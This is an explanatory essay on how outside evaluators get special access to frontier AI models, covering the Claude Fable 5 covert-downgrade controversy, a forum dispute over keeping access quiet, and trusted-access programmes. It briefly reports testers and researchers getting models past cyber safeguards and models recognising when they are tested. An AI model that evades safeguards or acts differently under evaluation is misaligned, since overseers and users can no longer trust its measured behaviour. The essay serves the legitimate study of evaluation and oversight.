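# Why AI labs may want special model access kept quiet, and what reliance on their goodwill does to independent evaluation

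## What special access is and how evaluators get it

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the company that trained an AI model tests the model or reviews the company's safety claims. The companies discussed here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few other frontier labs, which train the most capable models. Their outside evaluators include research groups such as METR, which tests how far models can carry out long technical tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Private security firms and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do similar work. Most of these evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or take over the work of AI researchers. They also want to know whether it behaves differently when it can tell it is being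 tested.

The lab is usually the first reader of an evaluation. Labs publish a long safety document, called a system card, with a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, external evaluators' findings inform the company's risk assessment and its decision to launch. Governments, customers and other researchers then read what is published, either as an excerpt in the card or as the evaluator's own report. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, so the outside results are the part of the evidence that does not come from the company selling the model.

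Special access is access to a model, or to information about it, that ordinary customers do not get. Anyone with an account can test a public model, and academics often do. Special access is usually voluntary, meaning that the lab can refuse, limit or withdraw it without breaking a law. Evaluators who need it therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies whose products they test. In July 2026 that dependence set off a dispute among AI safety researchers over whether an evaluator with special access should keep quiet about it, to spare the lab further requests.

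### Studying a model and using one

Some people want special access so they can study the model by measuring what it can do, finding out how it fails, or looking at what happens inside it. Others want to use it for programming or research because it is better than anything on sale.

*Model access for third parties* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, is mostly about outsiders' use of models. It warns of a growing gap between the models that lab employees use and those available to outside safety groups, and gives five possible causes, the most worrying first. Labs may never release their best models, or may release them months after their own staff get them. Safeguards may make the public version less useful. Prices and rate limits may keep outsiders from running a model as heavily as insiders do, and outsiders may lack the tools, such as further training, that insiders use to get better work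 from it.

One commenter under the post pointed out that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as the ability to retrain it, read its internal states, or write the opening words of its answer and see how it continues. Another recalled that outsiders could once get the base version of GPT-4 (the model before the training that turns it into an assistant) with little more than a message to OpenAI, but that most didn't care because it was much less useful than the finished product. Someone who wants to know what the later training changed, however, has good reason to want the base model.

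Labs also have separate access arrangements for defenders and evaluators. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, distinguishes between access for governments, for third-party evaluators and for cybersecurity researchers who use models to defend software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing serves defenders by giving the company's strongest models to organisations whose code could expose very large numbers of people to harm if attackers broke it. Defenders want patched software, whereas an evaluator wants a measurement that other people can rely on, so it has to know exactly which version of the model it tested.

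### What a lab can grant

Early access lets evaluators test a model before its public release. They often receive a snapshot, which is a copy the lab saved during training. Without early access, evaluators can report problems only after the launch. However, a snapshot may be weaker than the released product.

A safeguard-minimised model is a version with as few safeguards as possible. Safeguards are refusal training, classifiers (separate programs that monitor requests and answers for forbidden topics) and other measures that stop or weaken a model's help with certain tasks. Anyone who tests the public version measures the model and its safeguards together. A score of zero on a weapons test may mean that the model cannot produce the answer, or that it can and the safeguards stopped it. The difference matters because someone who steals the model or gets round its safeguards can use any ability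 the safeguards were blocking. To test the model without that interference, labs often train a "helpful-only" version. Anthropic used one for its expert red-teaming of Mythos 5 in biology and chemistry.

Evaluators need the safeguards switched on to test them. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a long commentary on the system card, UK AISI's testers took a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single cyberattack request, and two days to extend the method to longer, multi-step work. They could not have learned this from a helpful-only model. The right version therefore depends on what is being tested, and a thorough evaluator may need both.

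Chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and labs often hide it from customers. Reading it is a fairly easy way to find out why a model did something, and in particular whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The record can be incomplete, though, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and that this awareness does not always appear in the text.

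Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. An evaluator can use it to remove refusals or bring out skills that prompting alone does not, which gives a better idea of what a determined user could get from the model. A commenter on *Model access for third parties*, who favours wider access, conceded that a fine-tuning service might leak some of a lab's intellectual property and open new routes to misuse, which gives labs reason to hesitate.

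Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by prompting the model, such as what the lab's own tests found, how its engineers use the model, and what went wrong in training. Time and staff support determine how much an evaluator can do with the other kinds of access. An evaluator with an ideal version of the model but four days to test it will only have time to run its existing tests and report the results.

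The closest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Most evaluators have much less access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited model access, limited information and little time.

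Some of that caution is about security. For RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a task force consulted 39 experts, some of them from the labs, and matched types of access to their risks in a matrix. Evaluators can also make mistakes. In a post on third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI disclosed that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured an environment meant to be offline, and that the models under test could reach the public internet.

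### Claude Fable 5 and the limits of ordinary access

An evaluator can answer many questions about a model by buying a subscription, but the release of Claude Fable 5 showed where that isn't enough.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights (the numbers learned in training), went on general release with extra classifiers. These covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and told the user.

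The system card described another safeguard that worked differently. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, copied the original. Any request "targeting frontier LLM development" triggered the safeguard. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the machinery for a model's first and largest round of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of those chips.

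Fable still answered such a request itself, rather than passing it to another model, but Anthropic made the answer worse. The original passage named three methods for doing this. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activations while it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights to alter the model's behaviour and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it describes as apparent distress in the model. It says the version it launched did not raise that distress above the level of the model without the safeguards.

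By design, users could not see any of this. They got a weaker answer that looked ordinary, with no notice or refusal.

Anthropic said it added the safeguard because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but they do little against people who are willing to break them. In a statement that Willison (2026) reprinted two days after the release, the company said it hid the safeguard so that it could ship quickly. A visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that takes time, while an invisible one can aim at a narrower target with very few false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* adds that a visible downgrade shows people exactly which requests set off the classifier, so they can keep rewording until one gets through.

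Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The ordinary customer would be almost unaffected, but an organisation that regularly tests whether models can do AI research has a good chance of being among those affected. That capability needs testing, because Anthropic's own safety policy treats the automation of AI research as a potential source of catastrophic risk. An evaluator using the public version in that first week could have recorded a low score on such tasks without any way to tell whether the model was weak or Anthropic had weakened it.

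Visible safeguards also distort measurements, but evaluators can at least count how often they interfere. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, on both configurations. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safety refusal sent the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. These fallbacks coincided with the loss of roughly 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. That fraction is shaky, because the gaps are only a few points wide and Anthropic ran just 445 trials each for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The card also doesn't specify which classifier fired. If the safeguards had silently degraded Fable's answers instead, evaluators would have seen only the 84.3% score, without knowing that anything had interfered.

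The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, was appalled that a company could take away his access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety talk to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science down.

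Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* later raised the objection that matters most for evaluation. It argues that a lab's description of how it trained a model cannot guarantee how the model behaves if the lab can alter the model while it runs. An evaluator's report has the same weakness, because it describes the model the evaluator was given. If the lab can change that model from one request to the next without notice, the report may not describe what anyone else gets.

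*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* seriously considers but rejects a fair defence of the original policy, that it would have bothered very few people. If the safeguard fires on 0.03% of requests but the people behind 3% of requests suspect that it did, the suspicion does more damage than an openly announced downgrade that fires ten times as often. This seems right for evaluators, who can work around a restriction they know about by asking for another version or marking the affected results.

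Anthropic backed down almost immediately. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, it announced late on 10 June that requests for help with frontier model training would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8. The company told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June it revised the system card. Under the new text, app users see which model answered, and developers using the API, the interface for software, get a refusal with a stated category unless they have opted in to a fallback.

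The tradeoff was more false alarms, as Anthropic warned. User reports conflict, so it is hard to say how many more. One commenter under *Model access for third parties* called Fable unusable for some research because anything involving pretraining triggered a block, even with toy models. Another reported using it for about two million tokens of work on small and unusual networks without any problems.

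The reversal made the restriction visible but didn't remove it. A METR employee wrote in the same thread that being always subject to Fable's safeguards "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". Subscribers are now told clearly when Opus 4.8 has taken over, which is better than getting a disguised bad answer, but the evaluator still can't learn what the stronger model can do. Measuring that requires a version without the block, which only Anthropic can provide.

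### Evaluator access in 2023 and 2024

AI labs began giving outsiders special access for dangerous-capability tests only a few years ago, and the arrangements were informal at first. In the first half of 2023 METR, then a team called ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final model or the ability to fine-tune. The final model could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better than the early versions. OpenAI acknowledged that evaluators would need to test and fine-tune the launched version to judge its riskier abilities reliably.

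METR later asked people to stop describing this work as auditing. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release, and METR had lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires. It preferred to call the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations, and said it wanted formal arrangements with access commitments.

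By 2024, one critic who tracked the labs' safety practices was complaining that they hardly used external evaluators. The critic said many people in AI safety assumed METR had a standing arrangement to see models before release, but it seemed to have had no special access since those pilots. The critic could find only one recent case of a lab sharing a model with an outside evaluator before deployment, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK institute minimal access.

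The critic soon had to add a correction, because Google had also given a small set of outside groups several weeks with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn its safety filters down or off. That was a real concession, and more than ARC Evals seems to have had from OpenAI. How much it counted depends partly on what one means by evaluation. Labs often invited experts to probe a model freely for about ten hours each, which they call red-teaming, but the critic wanted tests by specialist teams whose standard task suites had taken, by a rough estimate, ten thousand hours to develop.

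### Who gets access now

Outside testing has since become a normal part of a major release, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic lists UK AISI as a tester of Mythos 5's cyber capabilities, safeguards and alignment (how far the model behaves as its developer intends). Andon Labs, a private company, contributed behavioural tests, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte took part in the biology red-teaming. Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE tried to break the cyber safeguards.

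METR assessed whether the model could automate AI research. It had API access to a pre-release snapshot, along with background information about earlier models and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR therefore relied on the wider evidence and concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, records that METR also tested the successor.

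These evaluators now work under firmer arrangements than the 2023 pilots, though they still depend heavily on the labs' goodwill. Anthropic engages them under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The details are in separate agreements between lab and evaluator. The METR employee in the LessWrong thread, asked whether METR could complain publicly about being denied access to a released model, answered that this "would depend on our agreement with the lab". The employee thought it would be unreasonable for a lab to block publication without good reason, and said that METR's reports always state which version METR tested.

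Some people want to replace such private terms with common standards. The best-known attempt comes from AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, a former policy research lead at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's framework, which has four levels of assurance and assumes that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Legislators have begun to act too, most directly in Illinois, which will require the largest developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028.

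Labs grant access for use through application schemes instead. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards of Mythos 5.1 for applicants who pass its Life Sciences Verification Program, and on 1 September it promised to do the same for cybersecurity in the near future. OpenAI has a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The schemes exist because the safeguard classifiers catch so much legitimate work. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

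A drug company can therefore apply for access through a form. Safety researchers whose work triggers the AI development safeguard seem to have had no such form. A commenter under *Model access for third parties* who listed the cyber schemes could not recall an equivalent for AI research, and the September card lists programmes only for life sciences and cybersecurity. These researchers have to ask the lab directly, and the responses so far have varied. METR has stated publicly that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for a pre-release evaluation. Apollo Research, according to another commenter in the thread, had no access to Fable without the strict classifiers. At the time of the thread, METR had not said publicly whether it had such access to Fable.

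## The argument for keeping access quiet, and what requests cost a lab

The dispute over keeping access quiet began in the comments on Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third parties*, posted on LessWrong on 1 July 2026. Nardo argued that outsiders working on AI safety should get models as good as those that lab employees use. These outsiders included METR, Apollo Research, forecasters, grantmakers, university groups and engineers who build safety tools. Nardo expected public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and guessed that the insiders' advantage in research speed could grow from twofold to sixtyfold. In *Third-party model access*, an index page on the same forum, Nardo (2026) named lab incentives as a possible bottleneck. One such incentive, which the commenters argued about, is that a lab that helps one group may then have to fend off requests from all the others.

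### The July 2026 exchange

The discussion began when one commenter reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for their group's work on AI control, the study of how to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do. Someone else asked whether METR or Redwood Research, a group known for control work, had any way to access models without the safeguards. A METR employee answered that, to their knowledge, METR had said nothing publicly about its levels of access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published.

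This confused another commenter, who asked whether METR's rules barred its staff from discussing access at all, and whether METR could complain publicly if a lab denied it access.

Someone then suggested two reasons an evaluator might want to "glomarise", or neither confirm nor deny that it has special access. Hackers and spies who know that an organisation has it will go after its API keys, the codes that let its software call the model. Other organisations may also start badgering the lab, saying "Well, you gave this org access! No fair!"

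The main commenter arguing against secrecy in the thread thought neither reason was strong enough. They thought it was more important for METR to be able to say whether it had a model without the restrictions on AI research and development, and that it would be "clearly very bad" if evaluators had barred themselves from raising the issue. They acknowledged that the case for secrecy might be stronger for cybersecurity.

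The defender of silence did not return to the point about hackers but stood by the one about badgering. The defender wrote that special access should be "as cheap and riskless as possible for the labs", at least while outsiders rely solely on the labs' goodwill. The objector replied that they were confused about "why we are making labs arguments for them". A few more requests would be "extremely, extremely cheap for them to say no to or ignore", and labs already routinely get such requests about evaluations. On this view, safety groups that hold back in advance work against themselves for no gain.

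The defender had also asked whether people at Apollo could talk publicly about special access, and had the impression that they could not. The question suggests that the objector works there. The objector replied that Apollo did not currently have access to Fable 5 without the strict AI R&D classifiers. METR discourages its staff from giving that kind of answer. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) counts confirming a lack of access as a slip that reveals information by exclusion.

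Both commenters want evaluators to have good access, but they disagree about how much trouble a refusal causes a lab and whether evaluators should consider that trouble at all. On the second point, the defender has a decent reply, because a lab that can withdraw access makes its problems the evaluator's too. But this reasoning has no obvious limit. A harsh finding probably causes a lab more trouble than twenty emails do, so an evaluator that keeps quiet to save the lab trouble would have an even better reason to soften its results.

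Keeping access quiet also conflicts with Nardo's campaign. Nardo urged people to push for access now because precedent might be hard to change later. But an organisation can only cite a precedent it has heard of, and citing one ("you gave it to them") is what the defender called badgering.

### Do the labs want silence?

The idea that labs would rather keep special access quiet is the two commenters' conjecture. Neither cited a lab, so the idea has to be checked against what labs have published and done.

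The Frontier Model Forum is the labs' industry body, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the closest thing to a joint statement from them. It recommends giving outside assessors only the minimum information they need, protecting training data and model weights, and having assessors show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. It also warns that assessments take a lot of time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. It doesn't list further requests for access among the burdens. That is weak evidence that labs don't mind such requests, since a lab is unlikely to say publicly that it does. Still, companies that complain of too few competent assessors have some reason to want more of them to come forward.

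METR has denied that a shortage of evaluators is the main obstacle. In an earlier forum discussion, one of its staff admitted that METR couldn't promise every top lab a thorough evaluation at short notice, but thought the labs' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck.

According to a comment under *Model access for third parties*, Nardo had asked some senior lab employees directly. They thought outsiders could help most by dealing in advance with whatever might make a lab hesitate, which Nardo took to mean mainly security. Nardo was not persuaded, because Anthropic had chosen its Project Glasswing partners for the importance of their software and not for having the best security. The conversations are second-hand and Nardo doesn't say how many there were, but they are the closest the thread comes to a lab's own view.

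Labs also publicise special access themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before deployment, and that their findings improved the safeguards. Anthropic also names its private testers in system cards. After starting Project Glasswing in April 2026, it told partners they were generally free to disclose their involvement and share their findings. METR has also publicly discussed its access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

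Some of these cases are weak evidence about the conjecture. A start-up can't easily complain that it deserves the same treatment as a government institute, so publicity about the institute's access puts almost no burden on a lab. The private evaluators are better evidence. The Mythos 5 system card disclosed that METR had a pre-release snapshot, so any reader could already have asked Anthropic for one. METR had not disclosed a narrower detail, whether it could use the released model without the AI R&D block. The relevant burden is therefore handling the extra requests that this detail would bring, beyond those the labs already invite by listing their testers.

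### What a request costs

The objector was thinking of the time it takes to read and decline a request. That takes little time, and a lab can avoid it by ignoring the request. Considering a request seriously takes longer, because labs have mostly negotiated special access case by case, with staff inside the lab advocating for a particular group and security teams able to block access.

Security review takes more work, but only for applicants the lab might accept. The lab has to find out who will use the model, where they keep their keys and what happens if an account is stolen. One commenter under *Model access for third parties* thought the added risk manageable if far fewer outsiders than employees had access, say a fifth as many. The same commenter expected the job to get easier, because labs will want systems that stay safe even if an attacker gets an employee's level of access, and those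 systems would also protect against a careless outsider. Another commenter thought the burden could grow, because access to non-public models may now need government approval. If it does, each serious request also takes up officials' time.

The hacker argument also belongs under security, since publicity could make access that a lab has already granted harder to protect. The argument has some force for a model that will help with cyberattacks, because a stolen key to it is worth a lot. But a lab can cancel a stolen key, which it can't do with stolen weights, and spies who read system cards already know which evaluators to target. An evaluator could also wait until its test is over and the key has expired before disclosing what access it had. The risk to a live key therefore justifies keeping the access quiet for a few weeks, but not permanently.

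Then the lab has to run the model for the evaluator. People who have done this disagree about how hard it is. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Someone who worked on an arrangement between METR and Anthropic remembered having trouble keeping a model available while Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment system and both organisations kept changing their contact people. But the same person thought that, once the setup exists, sharing a model only takes the click of a button. People disagree more about fine-tuning. One researcher thought it could be extremely expensive if a lab had no efficient method in place for a new model. Another replied that capability tests need only a few thousand examples, a small expense compared with everything else a lab runs.

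All of this matters for whether to grant access, but hardly any of it matters for whether to keep access quiet, because a lab doesn't have to serve a model to an applicant it turns away. If refusing the extra requests is a burden, the burden must come from something other than serving the model.

Nardo, writing the day after the first post, thought labs might worry that granting special access would look like favouring their friends, especially when the friend does work that the public, investors or governments find hard to understand. Safety evaluators are open to this charge because many know lab staff socially and share their concerns. The AI R&D block adds to the problem because it also affects start-ups and university labs, some of which would gain commercially from an exemption. News that METR had one could bring requests from people with no interest in evaluation.

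A lab may also get blamed for the refusal itself. It can defend a refusal as general policy if nobody has access, but if METR has it, a refusal to Apollo needs an explanation, and Apollo can ask for one in public. Saying no in an email takes little effort, as the objector claimed, but defending the decision afterwards might take much more. The angry reaction to Fable's hidden safeguard shows that researchers can make trouble for a lab over a decision about access. Their anger was mostly about concealment, though, so the episode doesn't show that an open refusal would cause a similar reaction. Secrecy may even make favouritism riskier for the lab, since a hidden exemption that leaks looks worse than one the lab announced.

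### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the argument for silence needs. Suppose that giving one evaluator access is worth 100 to a lab, because the evaluator finds problems the lab would have missed, and that it costs the lab 40 in review, computing and staff time. If nobody else hears about it, the lab is 60 ahead. Now suppose the news gets out and brings 20 further requests, all of which the lab refuses at a cost of r each. The lab's gain is

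100 − 40 − 20r = 60 − 20r

If the lab loses 1 from each refusal, it is still 40 ahead. It breaks even at 3. At 5, it ends up 40 behind and would have done better to give nobody access.

The lab prefers silence in every one of these cases, because it comes out 60 ahead instead of 40. But a lab that is 40 ahead still has no reason to withdraw, so the defender could be right that labs dislike further requests and still be wrong that evaluators need to keep quiet. Silence protects the evaluator's access only if a refusal sets the lab back by more than 3. The objector's claim that refusals hardly burden a lab implies that the setback is smaller than that.

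The number of requests matters just as much. The break-even cost is 12 per refusal with 5 extra requests, but drops to 0.3 with 200. The number should be small if only serious evaluators ask, because the Frontier Model Forum is probably right that few organisations can do this work. It could be large if everyone on Nardo's list asks for the best model to use in their own research. The defender's worry is therefore much more plausible for requests to use a model than for requests to test one.

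Timing weakens the argument a little further. Once the news is out, the requests come whether or not the lab keeps working with the first evaluator, so cutting that evaluator off doesn't reduce them. The lab can still refuse the next evaluator if it expects them to disclose their access.

Publicity can also help the lab, because customers, governments and possible employees may trust it more when they know that outsiders have tested its models thoroughly. One of the 20 requests may come from an evaluator as useful as the first, whom the lab would gladly accept if it knew of them. Accepting that evaluator adds another 60 and leaves 19 requests to refuse. The table shows the lab's gain in each case.

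| Cost of each refusal | Access kept quiet | Access public | Public, with credit worth 30 | Public, one request worth granting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 101 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 63 |
| 5 | 60 | −40 | −10 | 25 |

When refusals do the lab little harm, a credit of 30 is enough to make it prefer publicity. A single good applicant has a larger effect. Even if the lab loses 5 per refusal, it stays 25 ahead, so it would not regret having given access, although it would still have preferred to keep that access quiet.

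The credit column needs a caveat because a lab can get credit for scrutiny that nobody carried out. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had to correct that mistake about METR's 2023 pilots. If observers make a generous guess when a lab says nothing, the lab gets part of the 30 without disclosing anything. An honest announcement then adds less credit than the table suggests, and announcing weak access could reduce the lab's credit. METR has been willing to give labs credit they deserve. The staff member who discussed its capacity thought that if a lab offered a formal arrangement and METR was too busy to run a test, both sides would want to say publicly that the missing test was METR's fault.

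The last column covers evaluators who never ask for special access because they don't know it exists. Several people in the thread under *Model access for third parties* are in roughly that position. One reader had to ask in public whether there was a route to models without safeguards. Another, who was negotiating for computing power, wondered whether a contract with a European data centre was riskier than one with an American one, and whether to pay for a formal security certificate to look trustworthy to a lab. If an evaluator with access said what it had and what the lab had required, groups like these could stop guessing.

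The table also counts only the lab's gains. When a second evaluator finds a flaw the first missed, the model's users benefit, as does everyone else the flaw might have hurt, but the lab's 60 includes none of that benefit. Evaluators exist to protect those people, so they should be willing to annoy the lab a good deal before they agree that silence is worth it.

### Other reasons a lab might hold back

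Labs may be reluctant to give access for reasons other than being badgered with requests, in which case keeping access quiet wouldn't help much. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers*, a short forum post, gives the simpler explanation that a lab doesn't want headlines about researchers getting its model to do scary things. The post is about researchers who want helpful-only models, fine-tuning or a view of a model's internal activity, and it explicitly excludes auditors who assess the risks of a particular model. But the fear of headlines should apply even more to auditors, because their job is to look for such behavior.

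The release of Fable 5 shows how much an outside finding can harm a lab. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government became aware of their report, and an export control directive followed on 12 June 2026, three days after the release. Fable 5 went off the market for a time. Twenty unwanted emails are trivial by comparison. Labs therefore have good reason to be careful about who tests their models and what the testers do with the results.

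Labs' behaviour also fits a fear of headlines better than a fear of requests. A lab that mainly worried about headlines would be willing to name its evaluators in its system cards but would try to control the findings, for instance through non-disclosure agreements like those that covered METR's 2023 pilots. If requests were its main worry, it would leave the names out. The person who had worked on METR's access to Anthropic's models similarly said that, apart from the technical setup, a lab has to trust that the evaluator won't leak information or damage its reputation without good cause. Anthropic's account of its work with the two government institutes is also consistent with this, since the company willingly told the public about vulnerabilities that outsiders had found once it could add that the findings had helped it strengthen the safeguards.

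The same forum post mentions another theory, that labs withhold access because they want safety researchers to join them, and a researcher who can use the best models from outside has less reason to take the job. The post expresses doubt that this makes a real difference, which seems right for evaluators. METR couldn't do its job if its staff worked for Anthropic, so denying it access wouldn't recruit anybody useful. The theory is more plausible for individual researchers who mainly want a strong model to work with.

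Lab employees may not share that interest with their employer. A commenter under *Model access for third parties* told safety staff at the labs that they will probably be outside the leading company when their work matters most, since most of them work for a company that won't end up in the lead. Even at the leading company, management might restrict the best model to a small group. Employees who take this seriously would want outsiders to have good access now, because they may soon be outsiders themselves.

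Competition is harder to dismiss. One researcher who kept running into Fable's block thought it was more about competition than safety. Anthropic gave safety as its reason, but a version of the model that helps freely with AI research would be valuable to a rival even if evaluators kept their access quiet. A secure setup and a narrow purpose for the access would reassure the lab.

### Handling requests by rule

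If the burden of refusing comes mostly from looking unfair and having to defend each decision, a lab can reduce it by publishing criteria and letting people apply. Years before the July dispute, *Sharing powerful AI models* introduced an essay on controlled access for outsiders. When asked how to get labs to provide such access, its writer first suggested making it really easy for them. The defender of silence wanted to do that by keeping the number of requests down, whereas an application programme makes each request easier to handle.

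Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The model refuses less often and can look for malware and vulnerabilities in compiled software without the source code. Only security specialists whom OpenAI has vetted can use it.

Anthropic's version is the Cyber Verification Program. When Anthropic released Fable and Mythos in June, it told reporters it wanted to expand access through a more "systematic trusted-access program", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens Up Its Most Powerful AI Model To All*. At that point the Cyber Verification Program covered only weaker models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes the program at that stage as free, and open to professionals whose legitimate defensive work kept hitting the safeguards. They had to let Anthropic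 retain their data. Organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none were ineligible, according to the application form, *Cyber Use Case*.

The programme has since grown from a single level of access to three tiers, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* lists the tiers as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Organisations that use the API or an enterprise contract can apply for any tier, while people on ordinary subscriptions can apply only for Defense Access. This seems to be how Anthropic is keeping its promise to relax Mythos 5.1's cyber safeguards.

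Applying can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic approved a researcher three hours after its safeguards blocked them. It guesses that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a named organisation, such as published write-ups, conference talks or credited vulnerability reports. This is only one person's experience, but Anthropic would find it hard to approve applications in three hours if it had to negotiate each one.

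Members also publicise their access. Cycode, a software security company, announced that it had joined, which also served as advertising. Any competitor who reads the announcement can apply through the same form, so Anthropic has nothing awkward to explain. This is about the best evidence available against the defender's premise. Publicity is much less of a problem for a lab that grants access by rule than for one that grants it as a favour.

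Extending the worked example shows why. If a programme costs 30 to set up and 0.5 per applicant, twenty applications cost the lab 40. Refusing them one at a time, at 5 each, would cost 100, so the programme leaves the lab 20 ahead instead of 40 behind. The programme costs less than individual refusals once there are seven applications.

These programmes would not give an evaluator everything it needs, though. According to Cycode's announcement, Anthropic adjusts only the blocks on "dual-use" work, which has clear defensive uses as well as harmful ones. It still blocks requests such as writing ransomware, whoever asks. A penetration tester can work within that limit, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model *can* write ransomware still needs a safeguard-minimised version and a separate agreement. Data retention is also a bigger issue for evaluators than for most customers, since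 it may leave the lab with a copy of their test questions.

The expansion doesn't seem to cover AI R&D. The three new tiers are all for security work, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) doesn't mention AI research among the uses that Mythos 5.1's safeguards are designed to support.

An AI R&D programme would be harder to run than one for security work. A defender can point to published vulnerabilities and a company with customers, and defensive work looks different from an attack on a stranger's network. But someone studying how models learn may send exactly the same requests as someone building a competing model. Anthropic would have to judge potential rivals by who they are and what they intend, which invites the same complaints about favouritism that a rule is supposed to prevent. Approved security firms are also paying customers, whereas a small evaluator brings in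 little money.

A programme limited to evaluation would avoid much of this. There would be few applicants, they would need the model only for a defined set of tests, and a lab could require them to publish their methods and have no product to train. Until a lab offers something like this, evaluators of AI R&D capabilities have to negotiate privately. Theirs is the one area where the defender's worry about the next organisation to ask for access still has some basis.

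## What outsiders can infer when evaluators stay silent

When evaluators negotiate their access privately and don't disclose the result, outsiders have to guess what they got. The commenter who defended silence in July 2026 thought evaluators might want to "glomarise", so that outsiders would have no basis for guessing. The word comes from a dispute over American government records in the 1970s. Government lawyers have since worked out in some detail when refusing to confirm or deny something protects a secret and when it reveals the secret.

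### The Glomar response

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The CIA wanted to raise it without the Soviet Union finding out, and the billionaire Howard Hughes provided cover by announcing a ship that would mine the ocean floor. The ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, began the salvage in June 1974. Journalists learned of the operation after a burglary at Hughes's office, and the story broke in February 1975, according to *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from OGIS, the federal office that mediates public records disputes.

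Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, then asked the CIA for records of its attempts to persuade news organisations not to publish. The CIA refused to say whether it had any. Judge Wright (1976), in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, compared this to withholding a document that reads either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the CIA could refuse to answer, because the CIA first had to explain in public, in as much detail as possible, why it couldn't say whether the records existed.

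Officials used the tactic long before it had a name. An 1878 order told State Department staff to give neither affirmative nor negative replies about the department's business. The US National Archives found the order for *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* (2024).

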